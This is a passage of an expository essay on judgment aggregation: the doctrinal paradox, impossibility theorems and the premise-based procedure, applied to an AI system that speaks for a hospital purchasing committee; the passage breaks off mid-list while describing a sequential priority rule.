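# Combining a committee's judgments into one AI representative

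## How consistent members can form an inconsistent committee

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no views on connected questions into one set of views. Its central problem is that majority voting can produce a contradictory set of group views even when each member's views are consistent. Legal scholars drew attention to this problem in the 1980s, when they looked at how courts with several judges count votes, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since built a formal theory around it. The problem can arise in any body that has to give reasons for its decisions, and in an AI system that speaks for such a body.

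### One system, several principals

An AI representative of a committee is an AI system that states positions or acts in the committee's name. It might answer a supplier's questions, reply to a regulator, or accept an offer within limits the members have set. An ordinary assistant can ask its one user which instruction counts when that user's instructions clash, but a committee's representative has several principals (the people on whose behalf it acts), and none of them alone can say what the committee thinks.

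Current language models are trained on the assumption that they have one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point to two causes. Training data normally place every instruction under a single "user" role, and training on human feedback typically reduces people's preferences to one score. When several people address such a model, the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested join their messages under that one role, with the names attached as text. A single-user assistant picks the action with the highest utility for its user. For an assistant with several users, Yang and colleagues give each user a utility function and have the assistant maximise a weighted sum of these, subject to rules about whose authority prevails and who may see what. Someone outside the model has to set the weights, which determine how much each user's wishes count. A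 committee's representative also has the separate task of stating what the committee holds to be true.

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate supplier contracts while still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), a trade-press report from July. Researchers have also tried out systems that combine several people's views. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI as a mediator, which helps people who are present reach agreement, from AI as a representative, which takes part for people who are absent. On the researchers' public platform, each user's agent interviews the user, writes an opinion and ranks candidate statements, and a voting method picks one consensus statement from the rankings. A committee's representative has to do both jobs, because it combines the members' views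 and then speaks for all of them.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a design for legislatures that is closer to the committee case. Each lawmaker has an agent that states a position tied to the lawmaker's recorded vote, and a mediating model merges these positions into a joint statement. The paper also warns that a party's collective position may convey only part of the range of its representatives' views.

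People seem wary of leaving policy to a single AI. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 participants tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety: joining the discussion themselves, sending a personal AI agent, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Participants preferred the personal agent to the single AI, and most preferred taking part themselves to either. The single AI most resembles a committee's representative, although the other four people whose views it took in were simulated.

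### What counts as a judgment

Suppose a hospital asks a committee of seven whether to buy a diagnostic system. The members must judge whether the system is accurate (proposition *p*) and whether the hospital can afford it (*q*). They have all agreed in advance that the hospital should buy the system (*r*) if and only if it is both accurate and affordable. An AI representative will deal with the supplier.

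A judgment is the acceptance or rejection of a proposition. The agenda is the set of connected propositions on which the committee must take a position. Here it consists of *p*, *q*, *r* and their negations. A judgment set contains all the propositions on the agenda that one member, or the committee, accepts. A member who thinks the system is accurate but too expensive has the judgment set {*p*, not *q*, not *r*}. The profile is the list of all seven members' judgment sets. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any admissible profile and returns a judgment set for the committee. Majority voting on each proposition is the most familiar example.

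A judgment set should be consistent, meaning that all the propositions in it can be true together, and complete, meaning that it accepts or rejects every proposition on the agenda. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, but only four are consistent with the agreed purchasing rule. The committee can either say yes to all three questions, or say no to the purchase and no to accuracy, affordability or both.

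*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) treats a judgment as "an on or off affair" rather than a degree of confidence. A member who is 55 per cent sure that the system is accurate and one who is 99 per cent sure may both vote yes, and their votes count the same. A member may still judge that the system is *probably* accurate, but that is a different proposition, which the member again accepts or rejects outright. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) therefore separates the theory of judgment aggregation from the older, specialised literature on combining probabilities.

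Judgments also differ from preferences. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew this distinction in *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the article that opened the subject. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong or has a reason to reconsider. But if one thinks meat is healthier and the other thinks fish is, at least one of them is mistaken, and their disagreement gives both a reason to reconsider.

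This difference determines whether a conflict between reasons and outcomes matters. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia wants the better food and thinks the bistro has it. Lisa also wants the better food but thinks the rib house has it. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is round the corner. Two of the three would choose by quality, and two rate the rib house higher, so a vote on reasons would send them to the rib house. But two of the three want to go to the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that the friends should go there, since nobody has to justify a taste. The budgets in the study by Anthis and colleagues avoid the problem for a different reason. Averaging budgets that each add up to 100 per cent produces another budget that adds up to 100 per cent, whereas "averaging" consistent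 sets of judgments may produce an inconsistent one.

List and Pettit describe groups that cannot treat their decisions as matters of taste, including promotions committees, trusts that must follow a trustee's instructions, public bodies with a specific brief, and committees that award a contract on stated criteria. The hospital's committee is of the last kind, so it owes both the supplier and the hospital a decision that follows from its findings.

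### From a three-judge court to any group that reasons

Kornhauser and Sager's first case, in their 1986 article, was a criminal appeal. The defendant argues that the police coerced the confession and that the jury was improperly selected. Judge A accepts only the first ground, Judge B accepts only the second, and Judge C accepts neither. If the court votes ground by ground, each ground fails two to one and the conviction stands. Yet Judges A and B both believe that the trial was defective, and each would have reversed if sitting alone. Kornhauser and Sager thought the result unfair to the defendant, but granted that voting by issue can help a court treat similar cases alike.

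The better-known example is a contract dispute, which List and Pettit take from Kornhauser and Sager's later work. A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach. A second finds that the defendant did what the contract prohibited, but that the contract was not valid. The third finds both a valid contract and a breach, and so holds the defendant liable. If the court votes on each issue and applies the law to the results, the defendant loses, because two of the three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two to one.

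In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) called this the doctrinal paradox. They argued that neither way of counting is always superior, and that a court facing the paradox should discuss which method suits the case and then take a "metavote" on it. Others had noticed similar structures much earlier, including the French mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921, according to the encyclopedia entry *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*.

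The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the paradox does not depend on law. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the safety measure is effective. One doubts only the measure, one doubts only the danger, and the third accepts both, which is the same pattern as the judges'. Pettit preferred the word "discursive" to "doctrinal" because the problem arises whenever a group bases its judgments on reasons. He called it a dilemma rather than a paradox because each way out has a drawback.

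Pettit also set out when the conflict arises. If a decision requires every one of several conditions, the conflict arises when a majority supports each condition but only a minority supports all of them. If any one condition is enough, it arises when only a minority supports each condition but a majority supports at least one, as in the criminal appeal. With more conditions, the votes on the conditions can differ more sharply from the vote on the decision. List and Pettit give a version of the workplace case with a third condition, that the employees can bear the loss of pay. Each of the three employees rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two to one while all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

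Pettit's restatement both widened the problem and changed it. Mongin explains that Kornhauser and Sager had described a conflict between two methods of counting, whereas Pettit emphasized a contradiction within the set of propositions the group accepts. In the contract case, the court accepts that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, and that these two together establish liability, but it also denies liability. These four propositions cannot all be true. On this view, it no longer matters which propositions are the premises and which is the conclusion. Mongin grants that this may oversimplify legal reasoning, but it allowed List and Pettit to ask a general mathematical question about aggregation rules. They found that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting.

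### The hospital committee votes

The seven members of the hospital committee have now studied the diagnostic system and formed their views.

| Members | Accurate? (*p*) | Affordable? (*q*) | Buy? (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three members | Yes | No | No |
| Two members | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5 to 2 | Yes, 4 to 3 | No, 5 to 2 |

Every row except the last satisfies the purchasing rule. Five members accept *p* and four accept *q*, but only two accept both, and they are the only ones who want to buy. By majority, the committee therefore accepts both conditions for the purchase but rejects the purchase, a position that none of its members holds.

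No one could have inferred this from the totals for *p* and *q* alone. If five of seven members accept one proposition and four accept the other, the number who accept both can be two, three or four. If it is four, the purchase passes by 4 to 3 and there is no conflict. A representative that receives only these totals therefore cannot tell whether the majority judgments conflict. It needs the members' judgment sets, or at least their votes on the purchase.

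Suppose the supplier, who knows the purchasing rule, asks the AI representative whether the committee considers the system accurate, whether the committee considers it affordable, and whether the hospital will buy it. A representative that answers each question by majority will say yes, yes and no. The supplier can then point out that the third answer contradicts the first two, because the committee's own rule requires the hospital to buy a system the committee considers accurate and affordable.

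The representative has no good reply, because the rule lets the hospital refuse only if the system is inaccurate or costs too much, and the representative has just denied both. Three members voted against the purchase because of the cost and two because of the accuracy, but neither objection has majority support. The supplier also doesn't learn whether to offer a lower price or a better product. The inconsistency is visible only when someone reads the answers together, because each answer, taken alone, matches the view of a real majority.

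The representative could instead report the vote counts: five members think the system is accurate, four think it is affordable, and five oppose the purchase. This description is true and consistent, but it covers only the members' votes and does not establish the committee's own position. If the supplier asks why the committee refused, the counts do not include a reason that the committee has adopted.

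Spreading the questions over time does not prevent inconsistency either. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises already bear on the answer. Similarly, the hospital's supplier might ask about accuracy in March, cost in May and the purchase in June, when the representative already has two answers on record.

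An AI representative could give every supplier in this situation the same three answers, year after year, and still contradict itself. Kornhauser and Sager called deciding like cases alike "consistency" and used "coherence" for whether the rulings fit together under one set of principles. They showed that a court voting by majority will be consistent in this sense if each of its judges is.

If the committee is to have a position that is both consistent and complete, it must set aside at least one of its three majorities: the five who find the system accurate, the four who find it affordable, or the five who oppose buying it. A majority view that the procedure sets aside in this way is an overridden majority. The committee can avoid overriding anyone only by leaving some question open or by changing the members' minds. That gives whoever designs the representative five main courses:

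- The committee votes on accuracy and affordability, and the representative derives the decision from the results (the premise-based procedure).
- The committee votes only on the purchase and adopts no collective reasons (the conclusion-based procedure).
- The representative adopts the consistent judgment set with the smallest total disagreement with the members' judgment sets (the distance-based procedure).
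- The representative accepts a proposition only if the share of members accepting it exceeds a threshold above one half (a supermajority rule).
- The representative returns the conflict to the members and asks them to reconsider their judgments.

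## What the impossibility theorems prove

Majority voting left the hospital committee with a contradictory position. Switching to another formula, such as one with a different threshold or one that only a computer could work out, may not help, because List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a large family of such formulas must fail. Their theorem covers any function that turns the members' judgment sets into a judgment set for the committee, whether a clerk or a language model computes it. Later theorems specify more exactly which requirements conflict, and on which agendas.

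### List and Pettit's theorem

The theorem applies to any agenda that contains two separate propositions, *p* and *q*, together with "*p* and *q*" and the negations of all three. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, adds that "*p* or *q*" or "if *p* then *q*" would do as well as the conjunction. The hospital's agenda qualifies because the purchasing rule makes *r* (buy the system) equivalent to "*p* and *q*" (the system is accurate and affordable). List and Pettit set four requirements for an aggregation rule:

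- Universal domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible profile of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- Anonymity: if the members exchange judgment sets among themselves, the answer stays the same.
- Systematicity: the committee's view on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and the same criterion applies to every proposition. If exactly the same members accept *p* in one profile as accept *q* in another, the committee accepts *p* in the one if and only if it accepts *q* in the other.
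- Collective rationality: the answer is always a complete and consistent judgment set. It then also contains every agenda proposition that follows from the others in it, a property that List and Pettit list separately as deductive closure.

No aggregation rule for two or more members meets all four requirements. Majority voting in a group with an odd number of members meets the first three and always gives a complete answer, but that answer can be inconsistent.

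Three members are enough to show why every other rule fails too. Suppose they divide like the judges in the contract case: one accepts *p*, *q* and *r*, another accepts only *p*, and the last accepts only *q*. Together, anonymity and systematicity mean that the rule can depend only on how many members accept each proposition. Here *p*, *q* and "not *r*" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or none of them, and either result violates the purchasing rule. If it accepts all three, the committee refuses to buy a system it considers accurate and affordable. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept their opposites, and the committee buys a system it considers neither accurate nor affordable.

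The argument also works for seven members. If two of the four new members accept *p*, *q* and *r* and the other two reject all three, every proposition on the agenda gains two supporters. *p*, *q* and "not *r*" then have four supporters each, so the rule must again accept all three or none. For groups of even size, List and Pettit use a profile in which half the members accept *r* and half reject it, so the rule must accept either both *r* and "not *r*" or neither. Such ties are not the source of the problem, because it also arises in groups of odd size, where they cannot occur.

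Universal domain matters to this proof because a rule can give consistent judgments on one profile and fail on another. In the hospital's actual vote, *p* has five supporters, *q* has four and "not *r*" has five. Consider this rule: accept a proposition if three, five, six or seven members accept it, but not if four do. The committee would then consistently judge that the system is accurate but too expensive, and refuse to buy it. But the rule is absurd, since a fourth supporter turns acceptance into rejection, and it still fails on the profile with four supporters each. A committee that chooses its rule before it knows the votes needs one that works for every profile.

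### Replacing systematicity with independence

Systematicity is the most disputed of the four requirements. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, argues that it has no normative justification and is only technically convenient. It makes reasons and conclusions interchangeable, although reasons support conclusions and not the other way round. List and Pettit themselves called it demanding.

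Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that dropping anonymity while keeping systematicity leaves only dictatorships on the same agendas. A dictatorship is a rule under which the committee always adopts one particular member's judgment set.

The weaker requirement of independence allows the committee to use different criteria for different questions. It could require a bare majority to accept that the system is accurate and a two-thirds majority to accept that the hospital can afford it, as long as each result depends only on the votes on that question.

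Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, defends independence as a protection against whoever sets the agenda. Under an independent rule, the chair cannot change the committee's view on accuracy by adding or removing other questions. But the chair can still leave a question out and let the answers to the others settle it. Dietrich's example is a cabinet debating education spending, and the same problem arises with the hospital's votes. If the chair calls majority votes only on accuracy and affordability, the results imply a purchase. Voting only on accuracy and the purchase instead implies that the hospital cannot afford the system, although four of the seven members think it can.

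Dietrich closes the gap with a stronger form of independence, which also covers propositions that the agenda settles only by implication. Combined with universal domain and collective rationality, this requirement allows only dictatorships and rules that give the same answer whatever the members think. This holds for any agenda with at least two propositions that are not trivially related, including the hospital's.

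Ordinary independence is less restrictive than systematicity, and how much less depends on the agenda. Mongin calls the result that settles this the canonical theorem. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe found an early version in 2002, and Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman published the now standard version in 2010. The theorem keeps universal domain and collective rationality but replaces systematicity with independence and unanimity preservation (the committee accepts any proposition that every member accepts).

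On an agenda that is "path-connected" and "even-number negatable", only dictatorships meet these requirements. On any other agenda, at least one non-dictatorial rule meets them for a committee of three or more. Nehring and Puppe's version also requires monotonicity, meaning that extra support for a proposition never leads the committee to drop it. With this requirement, only dictatorships are possible on a path-connected agenda, even if it isn't even-number negatable.

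### Which agendas leave only a dictator

Path-connectedness can be pictured as a diagram with a dot for each proposition on the agenda and a separate dot for its negation. An arrow runs from one dot to another if accepting the first proposition, together with other propositions on the agenda, forces one to accept the second. These other propositions must be compatible with the first proposition, and also with the denial of the second, so that they do not entail the second on their own. The agenda is path-connected if one can get from any dot to any other by following one or more arrows.

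Even-number negatability depends on minimally inconsistent sets, whose propositions cannot all be true together but become consistent if any one is removed. On the hospital's agenda, *p*, *q* and "not *r*" form such a set. An agenda is even-number negatable if negating two of the propositions in one of its minimally inconsistent sets makes that set consistent. The hospital's agenda meets this condition because "not *p*", "not *q*" and "not *r*" can all be true together. Most interesting agendas also meet it, so whether the impossibility result applies usually depends on path-connectedness.

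List's proof shows how these connections concentrate power in one person. A set of members is a winning coalition for a proposition if the committee accepts the proposition whenever exactly those members do. Under independence, the winning coalitions for each proposition determine the whole rule. If an arrow runs from one proposition to another, every coalition that wins on the first also wins on the second, because the members can accept the helping propositions unanimously. So on a path-connected agenda, the same coalitions win on every proposition, and a coalition that can get a proposition accepted can also get it rejected. Even-number negatability then ensures that a winning coalition still wins when more members join it.

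The key step is that the overlap of two winning coalitions must also win. In the hospital's vote, if the five supporters of *p* can carry *p* and the four supporters of *q* can carry *q*, the committee must accept *r* to stay consistent. But only two members accept *r*, so those two must be able to carry it against the other five. Repeating this step leads to a core of members who belong to every winning coalition and win by themselves.

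Suppose this core had two or more members. Some of them could then accept a proposition that the others reject. The committee must accept either the proposition or its negation, so one side would win without containing the whole core, which is impossible. The core is therefore a single person, who is a dictator.

### Which theorems cover the hospital

The hospital's diagram has *p*, *q* and *r* in a top row and their negations in a bottom row. In the top row, *p* leads to *r* with the help of *q*, and *r* leads to *p* unaided. In the bottom row, "not *p*" leads to "not *r*" unaided, and "not *r*" leads to "not *p*" with the help of *q*. The same holds in both rows with *p* and *q* exchanged. Two more arrows run downwards, from *p* to "not *q*" and from *q* to "not *p*", each with the help of "not *r*". No arrow runs upwards, so a rejection never helps to establish that the system is accurate,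 that the hospital can afford it, or that the hospital should buy it.

The agenda is therefore not path-connected, as Mongin showed for the contract case, which has the same structure. The canonical theorem does not apply to it, and Mongin gives a rule that avoids the impossibility. The committee accepts *p*, *q* or *r* only if every member accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The answer is always complete, and it is consistent because all the members accept *r* exactly when all of them accept both *p* and *q*. Each result depends only on the votes on that question, unanimous views prevail, there is no dictator, and the rule satisfies anonymity. The rule is compatible with List and Pettit's theorem only because it violates systematicity, since in a committee of seven a "yes" needs seven votes and a "no" needs one.

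Part of List's proof still works on the hospital's agenda, because overlapping coalitions for "yes" still produce a core. Only the last step fails, since "yes" and "no" no longer need the same coalitions. Every rule that meets the canonical theorem's requirements here must therefore give every member of some fixed group a veto, and the committee accepts *p*, *q* or *r* exactly when everyone in that group does. If the rule must also be anonymous, the group has to be the whole committee, which leaves only Mongin's rule.

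It would serve the hospital badly. Since neither *p* nor *q* has unanimous support, the representative would tell the supplier that the system is both inaccurate and too expensive. That overrides majorities of five on accuracy and four on cost. All seven members would disagree with the statement, because each accepts at least one of the two propositions.

The claim that voting question by question on connected propositions must end in contradiction or dictatorship is therefore too strong. Mongin makes the opposite mistake in the 2018 chapter, claiming that without path-connectedness there is no collective inconsistency even if the other requirements hold. The hospital's agenda is not path-connected, and majority voting satisfies independence and unanimity preservation, yet the hospital's majorities still contradict each other. For such an agenda, the theorem guarantees only that some non-dictatorial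 rule works. Majority voting can fail on any agenda with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions.

### Voting on the purchasing rule itself

Suppose the members vote on the purchasing rule as a fourth proposition instead of settling it in advance. Mongin shows that the corresponding agenda in the contract case is path-connected, so the canonical theorem applies and only a dictatorship satisfies its conditions.

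The fourth proposition, the purchasing rule, supplies the missing upward arrows because rejecting it can help establish a "yes". In classical logic, an "if and only if" statement is false exactly when one side is true and the other false. If the system is inaccurate, one side of the rule is false. Anyone who accepts this and also rejects the rule must then accept the other side, that the hospital should buy the system.

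The unanimity rule can therefore produce inconsistent judgments. Suppose all seven members consider the system inaccurate. Six accept the purchasing rule and oppose the purchase, while the seventh rejects the rule and would buy the system. Since neither the purchase nor the purchasing rule has unanimous support, the committee rejects both. But the purchasing rule says not to buy an inaccurate system, so in classical logic the committee cannot judge the system inaccurate, refuse to buy it, and also reject the rule.

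Much of this analysis depends on treating the purchasing rule as a statement that is true or false of the case at hand. Members who consider the system inaccurate and oppose the purchase then count as accepting the rule, even if they think it is a bad policy. In the contract case, Mongin similarly questions whether a formula of classical logic can represent a legal doctrine, since a doctrine may be more like a command than a proposition. Even so, a committee benefits from agreeing on the link between reasons and decision before it votes, because the canonical theorem then no longer applies, although List and Pettit's still does.

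Franz Dietrich and Philippe Mongin extended the canonical theorem in 2010 to committees that vote on premises and derive the rest. Their version requires independence only for the premises and excludes only a dictator over the premises, but it still requires the committee to respect unanimity on every proposition, including the decision. Majority voting on the premises by an odd number of members meets all these requirements if accuracy and affordability are the only premises, but no procedure meets them if the purchasing rule is also a premise.

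This is the same problem as in the employees' vote on three conditions. If each of three members rejects a different premise (*p*, *q* or the purchasing rule), all three oppose the purchase. Yet every premise passes, and together the premises require the hospital to buy.

### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known impossibility theorem about voting in 1951. He proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting two requirements. The group must follow any preference that all its members share, and its ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two.

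A ranking can be expressed as a judgment set. A member who ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* accepts the propositions "*x* is better than *y*", "*y* is better than *z*" and "*x* is better than *z*". A set of such propositions is consistent if it contains no cycle. Arrow's requirement about pairs of options then becomes independence, and his requirement about shared preferences becomes unanimity preservation. List explains that the agenda of these propositions is path-connected and even-number negatable whenever there are at least three options, so the canonical theorem yields Arrow's conclusion.

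Majority voting can fail on rankings, as the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If one member ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*, another *y*, *z*, *x*, and a third *z*, *x*, *y*, then majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The hospital's solution doesn't work here either, because rejecting "*x* is better than *y*" means accepting "*y* is better than *x*", which is also on the agenda.

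The derivation covers only strict rankings, in which nobody is indifferent between two options. Mongin points out that Arrow's full theorem allows indifference and requires a considerably longer derivation.

### When the answers are quantities

Committees also have to agree on numbers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP). All three agree that GDP is the product of the other two figures, and each expert's estimates satisfy this equation.

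| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

The panel's combined figures are inconsistent. The median productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages imply 3,090 billion, but the average estimate is about 3,016 billion. An AI representative would make the same mistake if it quoted a supplier the members' median quantity, median unit price and median total.

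Dietrich and List prove that this is not a peculiarity of medians and averages. Their Theorem 1 applies to every "non-simple" problem, meaning one in which some combination of values for three or more variables is impossible although every smaller part of that combination is possible. No aggregation rule for such a problem meets six requirements. Universality (their name for universal domain), collective rationality and anonymity carry over from the yes-or-no case, with consistent estimates in place of consistent judgments. The other three are:

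- Pairwise neutrality: suppose the members form two camps, each with its own set of estimates, and the group adopts one camp's set. If the camps exchange estimates, the group must still side with the same camp.
- Issuewise independence: the group's estimate of each variable depends only on the members' estimates of that variable.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if one more member adopts the group's estimates, they remain the group's estimates.

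The median meets every requirement except collective rationality. Averaging also fails reinforcement monotonicity. Suppose half the members estimate 10 and half estimate 20, so the average is 15. If one member then moves from 10 to 15, the average rises above 15.

Yes-or-no questions are a special case, so Theorem 1 also covers the hospital. It excludes the unanimity rule because that rule violates pairwise neutrality. If four members say yes to everything and three say no to everything, the committee says no, siding with the three. If the two groups swap answers, the committee still says no but now sides with the four.

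Dietrich and List regard the first four requirements as hard to give up and the last two as more open to dispute. It is not obvious why a panel's view of GDP should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment, which determine it. The trouble with averaging in the GDP example comes from multiplication, because the average of several products generally differs from the product of the averages. When one quantity is the sum of others, as in a budget, this problem does not arise, and averaging fails only reinforcement monotonicity.

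According to List, averages of the members' probabilities are also coherent, so the hospital's committee could average its members' degrees of confidence in *p*, *q* and *r* without contradiction. It would still have to decide how much confidence is enough to buy the system, and applying one fixed cut-off to all three propositions can make its judgments inconsistent again.

### What the theorems leave open

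None of these theorems implies that conflicts are frequent. Universal domain requires a rule to handle every possible profile, so a single failure disqualifies it. The hospital's seven members can each hold one of four consistent judgment sets, so a rule for them must handle all 16,384 possible profiles. How often real committees produce the troublesome profiles is a partly empirical question.

The theorems do not show that all rules are equally bad. A dictatorship and the premise-based procedure both give up a requirement, but few committees would be indifferent between them. To choose well, a committee needs other criteria, such as how often a procedure reaches the right answer and whether it rewards members for misreporting their views. List considers independence the most promising requirement to relax. Giving up completeness helps less than it may seem to, because if the committee must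 still accept whatever follows from its judgments, the only rules left for the canonical theorem's agendas are oligarchies, under which the committee accepts exactly what every member of a fixed group accepts.

The theorems also assume that the same profile of judgments always produces the same answer. They therefore don't cover a lottery that adopts the whole judgment set of a randomly chosen member, though few suppliers or regulators would accept its result as the committee's reasoned view.

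The procedures open to a committee differ in the requirement they give up.

| Requirement given up | Procedure that gives it up |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | Return the conflict to the members until their judgments no longer produce contradictory majorities |
| Anonymity | Let one member, such as the chair, decide for the committee |
| Completeness | Conclusion-based procedure (vote only on the purchase) |
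| Completeness, and acceptance of whatever follows from accepted propositions | Supermajority rule |
| Independence | Premise-based procedure (vote only on accuracy and affordability) |
| Independence | Distance-based procedure (adopt the closest consistent judgment set) |
| The same criterion for "yes" and "no" | Unanimity rule: say no unless every member says yes (works on the hospital's agenda, but not on path-connected ones) |
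| Consistency | Majority voting on every proposition |

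## Settling the reasons first and deriving the decision

Under the premise-based procedure, members vote only on the reasons for a decision, and the committee accepts whatever decision those reasons require. List calls it the simplest of the promising rules available to a committee that gives up independence. Its defenders argue that a body that has to justify itself to others needs something like it.

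### How the procedure works

The procedure has three steps:

1. The committee picks out some propositions on its agenda as premises.
2. The members vote on each premise, and the committee adopts the majority view.
3. The committee accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from the premises it has adopted, and ignores any votes on those other propositions.

Let *Y* be the set of premises and their negations, and let *M* be the set of propositions that a majority accepts. The committee's judgment set contains every proposition on the agenda that *M* ∩ *Y* entails.

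List gives two conditions on the choice of premises. The premises must be logically independent, meaning that every combination of yes and no answers to them is possible. This guarantees a consistent result. If every combination also settles all the other propositions on the agenda, the result is complete. A committee with an even number of members also needs a way to break ties.

Accuracy (*p*) and affordability (*q*) meet both conditions, because each of the four ways of answering them fits exactly one of the four consistent judgment sets. A majority of the hospital committee accepts each, so under the purchasing rule the committee must also accept *r*. Its AI representative therefore buys the system, although five of the seven members oppose the purchase. The representative tells the supplier that the system is accurate, that the hospital can afford it and that the hospital will buy it,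 and these answers are consistent.

Two members hold exactly this position. With two premises and an odd number of members, at least one member always holds it, because any two majorities of the same committee overlap. This isn't guaranteed with three premises, as the employees' vote on the pay sacrifice showed.

A small change in the votes shows what giving up independence means. Suppose one of the two members who consider the system inaccurate but affordable decides that it is too expensive as well. This member opposed the purchase before and still does, so the vote on *r* remains 5 to 2 against. But the committee now votes 4 to 3 that the system is unaffordable, so it decides not to buy. Critics can object that the same votes on the purchase produced opposite decisions. Defenders can answer that the members' view of the cost has changed, and that a committee deciding based on cost ought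 to respond to that.

### Why a committee might have to reason as one agent

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with a common purpose will come under pressure to reason in this way. Such a group has to judge what opportunities it has and which means will serve its purpose. It usually discusses these questions openly, so it builds up a record of judgments. Sooner or later, only one answer to a new question will be consistent with that record, and the majority may prefer the other.

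The political party that List and Pettit describe reaches this point in September, when its earlier promises on taxes and defence limit what it can say about other spending. Pettit's 2003 chapter gives a variant of the example that includes the votes. In this version, the party promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide whether to raise other spending too.

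| Member | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, reduce it |
| B | No | No, reduce it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a way to pay for the programme he or she supports. A would cut other spending, B would cut defence, and C would raise taxes. The majority's programme includes no source of funding.

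Pettit argues that the party cannot accept this result. Actions based on contradictory judgments cannot all serve one purpose, and the party would become a "laughing-stock" among its followers and the voters. It therefore has to make its judgments consistent as a group, which Pettit calls collectivizing reason. If it did so by always dropping old promises that conflict with a new majority, nobody could rely on anything it said. It must usually follow its past judgments instead, so in September it should refuse to raise other spending, even though two of its three members want to.

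This argument is part of Pettit's theory of group agency. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had held that saying a group believes something is only an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do. Pettit objects that a group whose beliefs simply followed its majorities could be irrational over time. We expect an agent that believes *p*, and learns that *p* implies *q*, either to accept *q* or to give up one of those beliefs. A group can reliably meet this standard only if its judgments sometimes depart from those of its members. Pettit counts a group that meets the standard as an agent in its own right.

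Pettit denies that this is mysterious, since the members' judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure together determine everything the group believes. He also calls such groups persons, because others can hold them to what they have said, though he grants that they are of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

Pettit contrasts the party with a whole population. An opinion poll may find that most people want lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. It would be unfair to accuse the population of contradicting itself, because it never undertook to make its views consistent. A party that published the same three views would have no such excuse. A committee that appoints an AI representative is in the party's position, because suppliers and regulators can question the representative and compare its answers.

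Pettit also argues that members have to regard the group's commitments as their own. If they know that a group called S accepts *p* and accepts that *p* implies *q*, they will not conclude *q* on the group's behalf unless they also recognise that *they* are S. An AI representative could fail in a similar way. It might correctly report that the committee considers the system accurate and affordable, but then turn the supplier down because it treats the record as information about the committee and not as a limit on its own next answer.

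The theory allows delegation. According to Pettit, groups often let the full assembly vote on general matters and leave the rest to smaller bodies or officers. Members also count as endorsing the result if they could object or leave but do not. A committee could therefore vote on the premises and let an AI system draw the conclusion, though this leaves open who is responsible for what the system says.

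Pettit's argument supports consistency better than it supports settling the reasons first. As he points out, a group can also restore consistency by keeping its majority view on the decision and rejecting one of the reasons. His point about broken promises favours whatever the group said first, which could be the decision. If the hospital had announced in spring that it would not buy the system, and had voted on accuracy and cost only in summer, keeping its word would have meant overriding the majority on accuracy or cost.

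The case for settling the reasons first is strongest when someone outside the committee has set the criteria for its decision. The hospital's committee has to award a contract on stated criteria. If it found that the system met both and still refused to buy it, it would break its own purchasing rule. If it buys the system, it goes against what most members would have decided alone, but it can show the supplier and the hospital how the decision follows from its findings.

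### When earlier commitments bind later ones

List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, turned the idea of keeping past commitments into an exact rule. He called it "priority to the past", and his later review calls it the sequential priority rule. The committee takes the propositions one at a time in a set order. Let Φ₀ be the empty set, and let Φₜ contain everything the committee has accepted after step *t*. For a committee with an odd number of members, step *t* works as follows:

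- If Φₜ₋₁ entails the new proposition or its negation, the committee accepts whichever one it entails, regardless of the votes.
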